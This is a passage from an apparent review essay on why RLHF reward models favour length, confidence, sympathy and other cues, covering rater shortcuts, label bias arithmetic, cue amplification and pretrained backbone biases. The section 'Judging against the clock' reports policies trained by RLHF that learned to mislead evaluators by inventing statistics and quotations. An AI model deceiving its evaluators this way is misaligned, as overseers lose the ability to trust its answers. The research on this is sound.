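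Malaviya and colleagues also looked for conditions that lead people to take shortcuts, but found only weak correlations. The shortcut measures' correlations with passage length, the density of names in the passage and the number of questions a person had already written all lay between −0.09 and 0.16. This counts somewhat against the idea that fatigue and difficulty drive shortcuts, although the passages were at most 250 words long and people were asked to write no more than 32 questions, so few of them were probably exhausted.

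### Judging against the clock

A time limit should have the clearest effect when the material is too long to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge an AI's answer to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens. Reading the passage alone would take about 15 minutes at ordinary speed. The readers earned twice as much for a correct judgment as for a wrong one, and they used the whole three minutes. Ten programming students had ten minutes each to decide whether a program was correct.

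The researchers compared answers written before and after reinforcement learning. They trained one question-answering policy against a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes, and another against one fitted to judgements of answers to this kind of question. The error rate below is the share of all the evaluators' verdicts that were wrong. False approval is the share of incorrect answers they accepted, counting only items the policy got wrong both before and after training.

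| Task and source of reward | Error rate before → after | False approval before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the policies' accuracy, but evaluators approved their answers more often. Before the policy was trained, the evaluators who judged answers to questions were wrong about 40% of the time. After it was trained on the task-specific reward, they were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The trained policy had learned to invent statistics and quotations and to defend wrong answers with consistent arguments.

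The programming task shows a shortcut in unusual detail. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and judged the program by the results. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated more strongly with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than the programs' actual correctness did (0.49).

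Every evaluator had the same time limit, so the experiment does not show whether evaluators with unlimited time would also have been misled by the final answers. The raters whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model were told to do their best and had no time limit, yet the resulting policy misled the later evaluators about as badly as the one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. Removing the raters' time limit is apparently not enough to produce a safe reward.

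### Pay, fatigue, expertise and instructions

There is little evidence that better pay would make raters less hurried. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering test questions with and without a chatbot's help, ran one pilot with no reward for correct answers and another with a small reward. Average accuracy was slightly higher with the reward in 19 of 27 comparisons. Because these were separate pilots on questions with known answers, they suggest that pay increases effort somewhat, but they do not show that it would reduce a preference for long answers.

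Paying raters for quality also requires a way to recognise it. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a scheme that pays a bonus to raters who correctly answer check questions, chosen from preference pairs on which an existing reward model's confidence exceeds 99.99%. This may well catch people who click at random, but if the model's confidence comes partly from one answer being much longer, a rater could earn the bonus by picking the longer answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether raters agree with themselves, because comparison with experts works poorly when raters legitimately differ. A rater who always picks the longer answer would also pass this check.

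The evidence on fatigue is mixed. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average number of times they gave the same label in a row rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and the increase was fairly steady for two of the three. Agreement fell most steeply in the same late batches. It looks as if they began repeating labels without much thought, but there were only three of them, and later batches may have differed in other ways.

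*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found no such decline among people who compared 60 pairs of stories. Each person kept a steady pace, with median times per pair ranging from 108 to 418 seconds across people. However, each pair came to about 1,000 words, and each person also had to rate the stories on six dimensions. Finishing a pair in 108 seconds requires reading more than 550 words a minute, roughly twice the ordinary speed, so a person who kept a steady pace could have been skimming throughout.

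Experts should need shortcuts less, since they can recognise an error without looking it up. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 preference pairs, two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts judged every pair. The dataset defines an expert as someone with a graduate degree in the relevant field (*ResponseRank*, 2025). In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. These were probably the easier pairs, so the true rate of reversal may be higher.

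Expertise therefore changes some labels, but Jha did not examine whether the experts' choices depended less on length, tone or formatting. Expertise also isn't randomly assigned, so the two groups may differ in taste as well as knowledge. The experts don't provide a settled standard either, because the two experts on a pair gave different labels half the time over the whole dataset.

The best experimental evidence concerns instructions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that training people differently, or changing the interface, shifted the preferences they expressed even when the underlying reward stayed fixed. Participants in that study compared sequences of actions, not chatbot answers. In a closer case, Hosking and colleagues had some crowdworkers check an answer for errors before scoring its quality, while others only scored it. The first group's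 quality scores followed the reported errors more closely. The researchers call this priming, though part of the difference may arise because the same person reported the errors and gave the score, so one bad impression could affect both.

None of these studies randomly assigned raters to more or less time, pay or help on the same preference pairs and then measured how strongly each group favoured a cue. Such an experiment would not be hard to run, and counterfactual pairs, which differ mainly in length or tone, would suit it well. If raters with ten minutes and a search engine chose the longer answer as often as raters with one minute, hurry would be a poor explanation for length bias. If the raters with more time no longer favoured longer answers, hurry would be a very good explanation, though the hurried choices might still have been preferences of some sort.

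### Why shared errors do not average out

With enough labels, random mistakes cancel out, as developers often hope, but mistakes that favor the same kind of answer do not. Suppose two answers are equally good, raters who consider them properly split evenly, and raters are in a hurry in one comparison out of five. If the hurried raters pick at random, the labels still split 50–50. If they all pick the longer answer, it wins 60% of the time, because it gets half of the careful choices and all of the hurried ones. Collecting a million more labels would measure that 60% more precisely but would not bring it closer to 50%.

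Random errors weaken the preference for accurate answers. If careful raters would choose an accurate answer over an inaccurate one 80% of the time, random choices in a fifth of comparisons lower that to 74%, and the accurate answer's lead in score falls from 1.39 to 1.05. Unlike random errors, a common shortcut favours length or confidence, and it is harder to spot because raters who share it tend to agree. A developer who discards the raters who disagree with the majority may even lose the few who checked the facts.

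*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that individual raters frequently disagree about how much detail they want, although labels as a whole lean towards longer answers. This is compatible with raters taking a shortcut only some of the time, but also with most raters actually preferring more detail.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* applies the same reasoning to raters' emotional condition. Its hypothesis is that people who work under prolonged strain, for instance after reading many prompts about abuse or self-harm, come to favour answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. Let $p_0$ be the usual probability that raters prefer such an answer, f the fraction of labels that people give under strain, and δ the change that strain makes to the probability. The probability in the whole dataset is then

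$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

If a fifth of labels are affected and the preference in those labels shifts by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% in favor of the sympathetic answer, a score difference of 0.12. This difference is small, but policy training with β at 5, as in the earlier example, would multiply the odds of the sympathetic answer by about 1.8.

The formula applies even if raters work in different places and do not influence one another, because averaging independent raters does not remove a shift in one direction. Correlation between raters is a separate problem: it makes their labels less informative than the same number of labels from independent raters. For raters in groups of n, with a correlation ρ between members of a group, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives the example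 of 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, which is equivalent to about 48 independent raters. A percentage near 50 would then have a standard error of about 7 points instead of 1.6, so a batch of labels could lean noticeably towards some cue by chance.

The arithmetic is sound, but the values of f, δ and ρ are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in preference labelling. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation, where workers look at disturbing material all day. The hypothesis predicts that a rater's preference for validating answers should grow with exposure to distressing prompts, and that labels should drift within a working session. Testing the first prediction requires records of what each rater saw and when, which developers have not made public. Even if both predictions held, the hypothesis would explain a bias towards warmth and reassurance,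 but not a bias towards length.

Ghafouri and colleagues found weak evidence that unreliable labels can be skewed in one direction. In their data on harmful prompts, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, and removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between inconsistency and lower scores is a correlation, and the scale may account for part of it, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

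## Why reward learning might exaggerate weak cues

The copy view and the shortcut view both attribute the bias to the labels. Another view attributes much of it to training. On this view, raters slightly favour a cue, for whatever reason, and the reward model learns to favour it strongly. The evidence for this view comes from an influential 2023 study, research on the order in which neural networks learn, and experiments with other kinds of classifier.

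### A slight lean in the labels

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-7B on three datasets. Only WebGPT has labels from raters, who chose between long answers to questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from technical forums, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and the one written under a prompt meant to make it worse counts as rejected.

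| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |

The researchers generated eight answers to each prompt, correlated length with reward within each set of eight, and averaged the results. Of the datasets, WebGPT has labels that favor longer answers the least, but its reward scores correlate most strongly with length. This suggests amplification but does not establish it, because a correlation measures how regularly scores rise with length, not how steeply. On WebGPT, the reward model was only about six percentage points more accurate than a rule that always picks the longer answer, so it had learned little else that predicted people's choices.

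### How an easy cue gets ahead

Suppose that a reward model's score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, with weights w. For one preference pair, let d be the list of differences between the chosen answer's features and the rejected answer's. A training step on that pair changes the weights in proportion to

$$(1-p)\,d, \qquad p = \sigma(w \cdot d)$$

where p is the probability that the model currently gives to the rater's choice. Before training, p is one half for every pair. The first step over the whole dataset therefore moves each weight in proportion to the average difference in that feature between chosen and rejected answers. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, derive this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs with the same kind of loss and no separate reward model.

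If length counts as +1 when the chosen answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter, and longer answers win 60% of the time, the average is 0.2. A feature such as "gets the dosage right" might differ in only one pair in a thousand but always favour the winner. Its average is 0.001, so the first training update for length is 200 times as large, although length is a far less reliable guide. Most pairs resemble the dosage example in that the reason for the choice is particular to the pair. The updates from different pairs therefore point in different directions and largely cancel out, except that the pairs in which the longer answer won all increase the reward for length.

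Research on simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, leads to the same expectation. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reviews this work. Networks first learn differences between the averages of two classes, then how features vary together, and only later more complex statistics. Similarly, language models' predictions follow overall word frequency very early in training. A difference in average length is about as simple as a pattern can be. But the review also mentions that networks may instead favour the most frequent patterns, which happen to be simple in most data.

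A reward model that learns length early does not necessarily exaggerate it. As the weight on length grows, p rises for the pairs in which the longer answer won, so those pairs push the weight up less. The model also becomes confidently wrong about the pairs in which the shorter answer won, so those pairs push the weight down more. If length is the only feature, the two forces balance when the model gives the longer answer exactly a 60% chance of winning, a score difference of 0.41, which matches the raters' preference. The loss therefore limits the weight on length, and anyone who argues that reward learning exaggerates the cue has to explain why that limit would fail.

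Reward learning might exaggerate weak cues if training stops before the network can recognise quality. Suppose raters care only about accuracy and choose the more accurate answer 80% of the time, and the more accurate answer is also the longer one in 70% of pairs. The longer answer then wins 62% of the time. A network that can measure length but can't yet judge accuracy will score the longer answer 0.49 higher. When two answers are equally accurate, it will predict that raters choose the longer one 62% of the time, although they would actually split evenly. Once the network can judge accuracy, the best weight on length is zero.

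The other reason is memorisation. A large network can reduce its loss on pairs where the shorter response won by memorising them, without changing its general rule. Those pairs then stop lowering the weight on length, while pairs where the longer response won still raise it a little. As a result, the model would apply an exaggerated preference for length to every pair it hadn't seen.

Moya and colleagues prove a related result about the end of training. With unlimited data, the model will generically keep some weight on an irrelevant feature if that feature differs on average between chosen and rejected answers, or if it correlates with features that matter. "Generically" allows for exceptions such as the accuracy example, where the two effects cancel exactly. The proof assumes small score differences and a model that is linear in its features. It shows only that the weight is not zero, which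 would also be true of a model that faithfully copied biased labels.

Their experiments do show how much a model can come to depend on such features. They trained a language model with DPO to choose between hotels by price, distance and rating, using data in which irrelevant details, such as the building's age, correlated with quality. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on data with the same correlation, 74% when the correlation was removed, and 64% when it was reversed. According to the theory, more data of the same kind would not have helped, because it would contain the same correlation.

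*Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), used a cue closer to those in reward models. The safer of two answers always won, and it usually contained more emojis. The training data also included 500 randomly chosen corrective pairs. Each pair contained the same answer with and without its emojis, and either version was equally likely to win. Even so, when the safer answer had fewer emojis, the model preferred it only 59.3% of the time. The model may have relied on emojis, the weaker cue, because they are easier to detect than safety.

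### Confident predictions that follow length

Singhal and colleagues looked for signs of this process in their own reward models. For each training pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's after every pass through the data except the first, then averaged the differences. A large positive average means the model was confident and right, and a large negative one means it was confident and wrong. They then sorted the pairs by this average and checked how often the chosen answer was the longer one at each level.

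Most pairs had averages close to zero, so the model had learned hardly anything about them. Among the rest, the longer answer was nearly always the preferred one in pairs the model got confidently right, and usually the rejected one in pairs it got confidently wrong. The model's confident predictions were therefore mostly based on length, even for pairs it had trained on several times. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer is preferred, has a disproportionate effect on the fit.

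The mechanism predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that the easy pairs cause the bias. Any model that has learned little besides length will be most confident on pairs whose responses differ most in length, even if it reproduces the length bias in the labels exactly. The averages also exclude the first pass through the data, when a model would probably learn a cue as simple as length, so they can't show which pairs it learned the cue from.

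The researchers tested this more directly by training new reward models on roughly the half of the data where the first model had low confidence. If the easy pairs were responsible for the correlation with length, it should have collapsed. It fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD and from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT, the dataset with human labels. Accuracy fell on all three. At least on WebGPT, easy pairs seem to explain little of the correlation, unless some of the remaining pairs are easy for the new model.

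Another change to the data had a larger effect. When the researchers added pairs in which a rejected answer beats an answer to an unrelated prompt, the correlation on WebGPT fell to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy. The new pairs probably trained the model to penalize length, because their losing answers had won the comparisons for their own prompts and so would tend to be longer. The drop therefore does not prove that the original labels never required so much reliance on length. Balancing the original pairs by length, the more obvious experiment, gave mixed results.

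### What the policy gained

The study's best-known figures describe the policy rather than the reward model. Training against the WebGPT reward model lengthened the policy's answers from 100 tokens to 230 on average. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

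The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks because the WebGPT policy's answers grew so much during training that few length bands contained answers from both before and after. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the lengths closer together. The share of the gain not explained by length was then 15%, so length still accounted for most of it.

The researchers then trained a policy without the reward model, rewarding only length. For WebGPT, the reward peaked at 156 tokens. Language models judging in place of humans preferred this policy's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. On the other two datasets, the length-only policy's win rate was one percentage point higher than that of the policy trained on the learned reward.

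Even if those judges favour longer answers, that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time, though these answers were longer (141 tokens) than those of the policy trained on length (118). Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty steered that policy towards more descriptive answers and away from padding.

None of this shows how the reward model came to favour length, or whether it favours length more than the labels do, since policy training can amplify even a bias that the reward model copied accurately from the labels. Answers can also get longer without any learned preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a case in which developers trained a policy against a rubric, a checklist of things a good answer should contain, and answers still grew longer because a longer answer can satisfy more items.

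### Exceptions that models memorise

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly described these problems as shortcut learning, which means relying on features that predict the training labels but not what the labels are supposed to measure. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* treats long-windedness, an agreeable tone and sycophancy as examples of shortcut learning, and *DynaCF* (2026) proposes another remedy. The term fits the view that reward learning exaggerates weak cues well, but it also covers a model that accurately reproduces a misleading pattern in its training data.

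In July 2026, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova reported in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* that reward models learn shortcuts and fail on new preferences. They used two datasets of human choices, Community Alignment and PRISM, the second of which contains answers from 21 language models. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models based on Llama-3.2-1B on overlapping parts of the data, so that 20 models had seen any given pair of answers and five had not. If the 20 predict the rater's choice much better than the five, they have memorised that choice and could not have worked it out from the other pairs.

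Memorisation was greatest where the preferred answer broke a simple rule. Models predicted the choice well without having seen the pair when people preferred the longer or more complex answer, but often had to memorise pairs where people preferred the shorter one. In PRISM, the pairs that models got right only after seeing them typically had very brief winners, sometimes a single word. Models also predicted that people would prefer an answer that did what the user asked, and had to memorise the cases where people preferred a refusal.

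These are the memorised exceptions that would disable the brake, and Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models overgeneralise simple cues. But they did not measure whether the models favoured length more than the labels did. If the labels favour the longer response 60% of the time, a model that matches them accurately will also give a shorter winner in an unseen pair only a 40% chance, and would need to memorise that pair to do better. They describe their results as associations, not causal estimates, and each figure for unseen pairs comes from only five models.

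The models predicted most unseen pairs correctly, and their failures were concentrated among the exceptions, so "fail on new preferences" is also too strong. Not every cue behaved like length, either. The measures of sycophancy made little difference overall, and models did worse on unseen pairs in which only the preferred answer adopted the user's framing without question. If the models had exaggerated a preference for agreement, they should have done well on those pairs.

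One shortcut the models relied on heavily in PRISM was the recognisable style of the language model that wrote each answer. They also learned best the pairs of answers whose user ratings differed most, although these should need the least memorising. That may be partly because the training objective included the size of the rating gap.

### When classifiers amplify a correlation

Amplification is easier to study when the experimenter controls the cue. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) trained networks to sort images into two classes. They inverted more images in one class than in the other, so inversion, which a network can easily detect, became an imperfect clue to the right answer. The networks then predicted the class with more inverted images more often than the data warranted.

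When inversion pointed to the right class for 80% of images, amplification was strongest early in training. The networks quickly became accurate on images that fitted the pattern but were slower to learn the exceptions. As they learned them, amplification declined, apart from a slight rise near the end. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the networks had to predict inversion and the picture's content was the clue, the networks at first relied on the clue less than the data warranted. In another experiment, the researchers blended two pictures, one carrying the label and one carrying the clue, and amplification appeared only when the clue was more visible than the label.

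Small and very large networks amplified the correlation more than mid-sized ones. Hall and colleagues suspect that a small network can learn only the easy clue, while a large one also learns the harder clue, and the easy one then makes it overconfident. More data reduced amplification, except that networks trained on very little data hardly amplified the correlation at all, presumably because they had not learned it.

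Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, found a related effect of scarce data. Classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method, put too much weight on features that only weakly predict the label, and the excess shrank as the data grew. If many weak features favor the same label, the small excesses add up. This could matter for reward models, because length, lists, headings and bold text often occur together, and each weakly predicts which answer people chose.

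These results may not fully carry over to reward models, because both studies count final verdicts, which exaggerate differences in probability. A classifier that correctly gives one class a 60% chance will choose that class every time. Leino and colleagues prove that, for this reason, even the best possible classifier can overpredict the more common class. If that class makes up three quarters of the data and the features are weak, the classifier will predict it almost every time. A reward model gives graded scores, so it need not have this problem, although best-of-N selection brings it back. The excess weights that Leino and colleagues measured, however, would affect graded scores as well.

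Theoretical work supports the idea that rarer patterns take longer to learn. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) derive a minimum amount of extra training that a model needs before it learns the traits of a minority group. In preference data, the minority would be the pairs in which a short response won. However, in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) find that stopping training early can sometimes reduce amplification, and that some differences persist however large the model is. They use "amplification" in a different sense, to mean that the gap in error between two groups is wider when one model learns both groups than when each has its own model.

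The best evidence on how reward models change as they grow comes from *WorldPM* (2025). Its models quickly learned the pairs in which people chose the longer answer, and spent most of training gradually learning the pairs in which people chose the shorter one, much as Hall and colleagues' networks did with images. The models' predictions correlated more strongly with style than people's preferences did. Part of that difference could arise because predictions are less noisy than individual choices, but the difference tended to shrink with more data and larger models, as we would expect if reward learning exaggerates weak cues.

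If this account is right, the WebGPT reward model was likely to exaggerate weak cues, because it had only 7 billion parameters and was trained on fewer than 20,000 pairs. Larger models with more data should exaggerate less. The account also predicts that training will exaggerate preferences for length and formatting most, because these are much easier to detect than quality. An exaggerated preference for agreement with false beliefs would be more surprising, because detecting such agreement requires inferring what the user believes and whether the answer endorses it.

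## Biases that arrive with the pretrained model

How easily a reward model picks up a cue depends partly on what its pretrained backbone has already learned. The backbone may have several billion weights, while the scoring layer that developers add has only a few thousand. The backbone's internal representations could make some features of an answer easier to use in scoring than others, and it may already favour certain answers before training on preference pairs begins. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) listed the influence of base models on reward models as an open question, and suggested that the base model might also affect which parts of the preference data are learned. The best evidence since then concerns values and identity, and there is much less about length or confidence.

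### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

The contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" described earlier came from exhaustive token search. The researchers pair a question with each token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model's vocabulary, as if that token were the whole answer, and rank the tokens by the reward model's score. Because the search covers every one-token answer, it finds the highest and lowest scores among them without sampling.

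To measure the contrast, Christian and colleagues used a psychological dictionary of words about agency, meaning individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and communion, meaning relationships ("love", "friends"). They tested ten leading public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, with 27 prompts asking for the best thing in the world and 27 asking for the worst.

When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. A reward model that scored certain words highly regardless of meaning would do so under both questions, so the reversal suggests that the differences are related to what the words mean.

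The averages differed by about four-tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the distributions are bell-shaped, a random draw from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Llama-based models favored agency only relative to Gemma-based models. Communion words still outnumbered agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, by an average of 3.7 to 2.3. For Gemma-based models, the averages were five and zero.

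The results were less clear for a dictionary of moral words. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher as answers to the best-thing questions, and Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher. But each group also ranked the same words higher as answers to the worst-thing questions, so these three differences may reflect the words more than the values.

The ten public models also differ in size, training data and training methods. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion, so a difference between the two families could come from size. To attribute the lean to the backbone, Christian and colleagues needed to find it in the language models themselves.

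### The reward implied by two language models

The first test measured the probabilities that two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. The split was the same as in the reward models. It appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions, so it was there before anyone had trained these models on preferences.

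The researchers then expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. The formula for ideal policy training given earlier says how a starting model and a reward together determine the trained policy. It can also be run backwards. Given any two language models π₁ and π₂, it yields the reward that would turn the first into the second:

$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y) = c(x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

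The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it does not affect the ranking. An answer has a high implicit reward if π₂ gives it more often than π₁ does. This description is useful even if neither model was trained from the other.

The raw formula has a practical flaw. Suppose Gemma answers "Love" 60% of the time and Llama 20% of the time. The log ratio is −1.1. Now take a nonsense token to which Gemma gives a probability of one in a trillion and Llama one in a billion. Its log ratio is 6.9, although neither model would ever produce it. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, p under the first model and q under the second:

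$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

"Love" now scores −0.44 and the nonsense token scores almost zero. As a check, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and the weighted score ranked all ten highest.

The reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B ranks "Freedom" first among 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" second from last. The pair of asterisks that marks bold text came last, so the largest single difference in Gemma's favour was in formatting. That difference almost vanished when the researchers compared the same Llama model with larger Gemma models, but the difference in values persisted. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), and the gap generally grew with model size.

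This evidence shows where the bias was before preference training, but not how it gets into a reward model's scores. A reward model no longer has the layer that produced the word probabilities. It scores "Love" from the network's internal state after that word, which the language model would have used to predict what came next. Christian and colleagues do not settle how the bias carries over.

### What preference training does to the gap

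The strongest part of the study is a set of controlled training runs. The researchers trained reward models on the instruction-following versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and preference pairs for both. They used the Skywork dataset, which has about 77,000 pairs, and samples of between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search.

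On Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints. It levelled off about a third of the way through training but never closed. The largest changes in word scores brought the models closer together. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "families" higher and "decision" lower.

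More data brought the two models closer together, though it took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring them close, and the choice of dataset made little difference. A reward model built on a third backbone, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its lean did not shrink during training on Skywork, and a gap remained after 106,000 pairs.

Christian and colleagues also found a striking gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. This is weaker evidence that pretrained biases persist than so much training would normally provide, because that team's method is designed to preserve much of the backbone. It keeps the next-word layer and penalises the network for losing its ability to generate text. The controlled runs may also have preserved more of the backbone than usual, because they trained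 a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed.

One-word answers are also very different from the responses in preference data. A label comparing two paragraphs about a tax form reveals almost nothing about whether love is greater than freedom, so the labels do little to counter the backbone's bias on such questions.

### Identity prefixes, where the backbones converge

A study of a different bias reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) gave a reward model two versions of the same answer that differed only in a short opening statement, such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." They recorded which version the model favoured. An unbiased model would favour each prefix half the time.

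In one study, researchers trained reward models from seven pretrained models, with 350 million to 13 billion parameters, on answers from a legal advice forum, using upvotes as labels. The reward model based on Llama 2 7B favoured answers prefixed with "I am a woman." over answers with no prefix in 98.8% of comparisons. Adding that prefix to only the worse answer cut the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points. All seven reward models were strongly biased. Across the gender prefixes, their win rates differed from 50% by an average of 36 to 48 percentage points.

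Kumar and colleagues then tested the backbones without preference training by asking each which of two answers was better. The backbones had different preferences. For example, Flan-T5-Large strongly favoured "white" over "hispanic", and Falcon-7B did the reverse. After training on forum data, the models all favoured "woman" among the gender prefixes and "black" among the racial ones, though the racial results were noisier.

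The direction of the bias also changed with the dataset. Reward models built on the same backbones but trained on Anthropic's dialogue data favoured answers with no prefix, and tended to favour "white" over "black". Because the backbones were the same, this is the best evidence in the study that the bias did not come from them. When the researchers added copies of the training pairs with random prefixes and unchanged labels, the preference between "woman" and "man" nearly disappeared.

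The study has some weaknesses. It tested the untrained and trained models with different procedures, so the two sets of figures are not on the same scale. Its reward models also took both answers as input together, whereas an ordinary reward model scores each answer separately. The researchers did not measure how often the forum's votes favoured people who introduced themselves in this way, so the trained models may have either copied or amplified a bias in the labels.

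### Whether the two findings conflict

Most of the apparent conflict disappears once it is clear what each study measured. Suppose that after training, a reward model with backbone i favours some cue by

$$\text{lean}_i = s + b_i$$

where s is the part that every model acquires from the shared data and training, and $b_i$ is what remains of the backbone's own lean. Christian and colleagues measured the difference between families, $b_1 - b_2$, from which s drops out. Kumar and colleagues looked mainly at direction, which s decides whenever it is larger than the backbones' contributions.

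If s is 1.5 and two backbones contribute +0.3 and −0.3, the leans are 1.8 and 1.2. One model then favours the cue 86% of the time and the other 77%. Both favour it, so they have converged in Kumar and colleagues' sense, but the families still differ. The Llama and Gemma runs are consistent with this, since training moved the two models closer together without making them equal.

The studies differ on how much data it takes to change a bias from the pretrained model. The forum datasets, with on the order of 10,000 pairs, were enough to give every model a bias in the same direction, while the gap over agency and communion took about ten times as many pairs to shrink. Forum votes may contain more information about how people introduce themselves than ordinary preference pairs contain about love and freedom. This is only a guess, because the exact phrase "I am a woman." is presumably rare in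 forum answers too.

If the explanation is right, a bias from the pretrained model should last longest when the preference data contains little information about it. A length bias should fade sooner, because the two answers in almost every pair differ in length, so almost every label carries some information about it. A bias toward unwarranted confidence might last longer if few pairs compare a hedged answer with a confident one that has the same content.

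### Length, hedging and agreement

No published study appears to show a length or confidence bias passing from a backbone into a reward model. Such a study would have to measure the bias of several backbones before preference training, train them all on the same pairs, and check whether the differences remained. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) meets some of these requirements. It tests four reward models, built on Gemma and Llama backbones and trained on the same data, on length, jargon and other cues, but its main results are averages over the four models.

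The closest evidence is in *One Bias After Another*, which tested three reward models that the developer Skywork trained in the same way on different backbones, and one that the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) built on Llama but trained differently. The first two columns below show how many percentage points accuracy fell when the researchers added a hedge to the correct answer or made it much longer. The last column shows how often the model favoured a user's wrong suggestion in the test described earlier.

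| Developer and backbone | Hedged | Lengthened | Followed wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 27.1 | 7.5 | 30.8% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 23.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | 11.8 | 43.1% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 22.6 | 25.0 | 58.3% |

All four models penalised hedging and extra length. On length and agreement, the two Llama-based models from different developers differed more than the two 8-billion-parameter models that Skywork trained on different model families. This suggests that training matters more than family for those two cues. For hedging, both differences were small. The comparison covers only four models and does not test their backbones before reward training, so it offers only a hint. It also cannot detect a bias that Llama and Qwen share.

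Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, isolated the effect of pretraining more cleanly. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They built reward models on each copy from the same preference data. The reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when each was used to pick the best of 16 new answers, two models from different pretraining runs picked different answers more than half the time.

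So chance differences in pretraining can affect individual scores, but they did not determine which surface cues the reward models favoured. When the researchers optimised policies against groups of these reward models, the summaries still became too long and the assistant's answers still fell into stock formats, because the reward models in a group made the same mistakes. This is evidence against the individual backbone as the source of those biases. But all five copies learned from the same collection of web pages, so they could have acquired the same biases from it.

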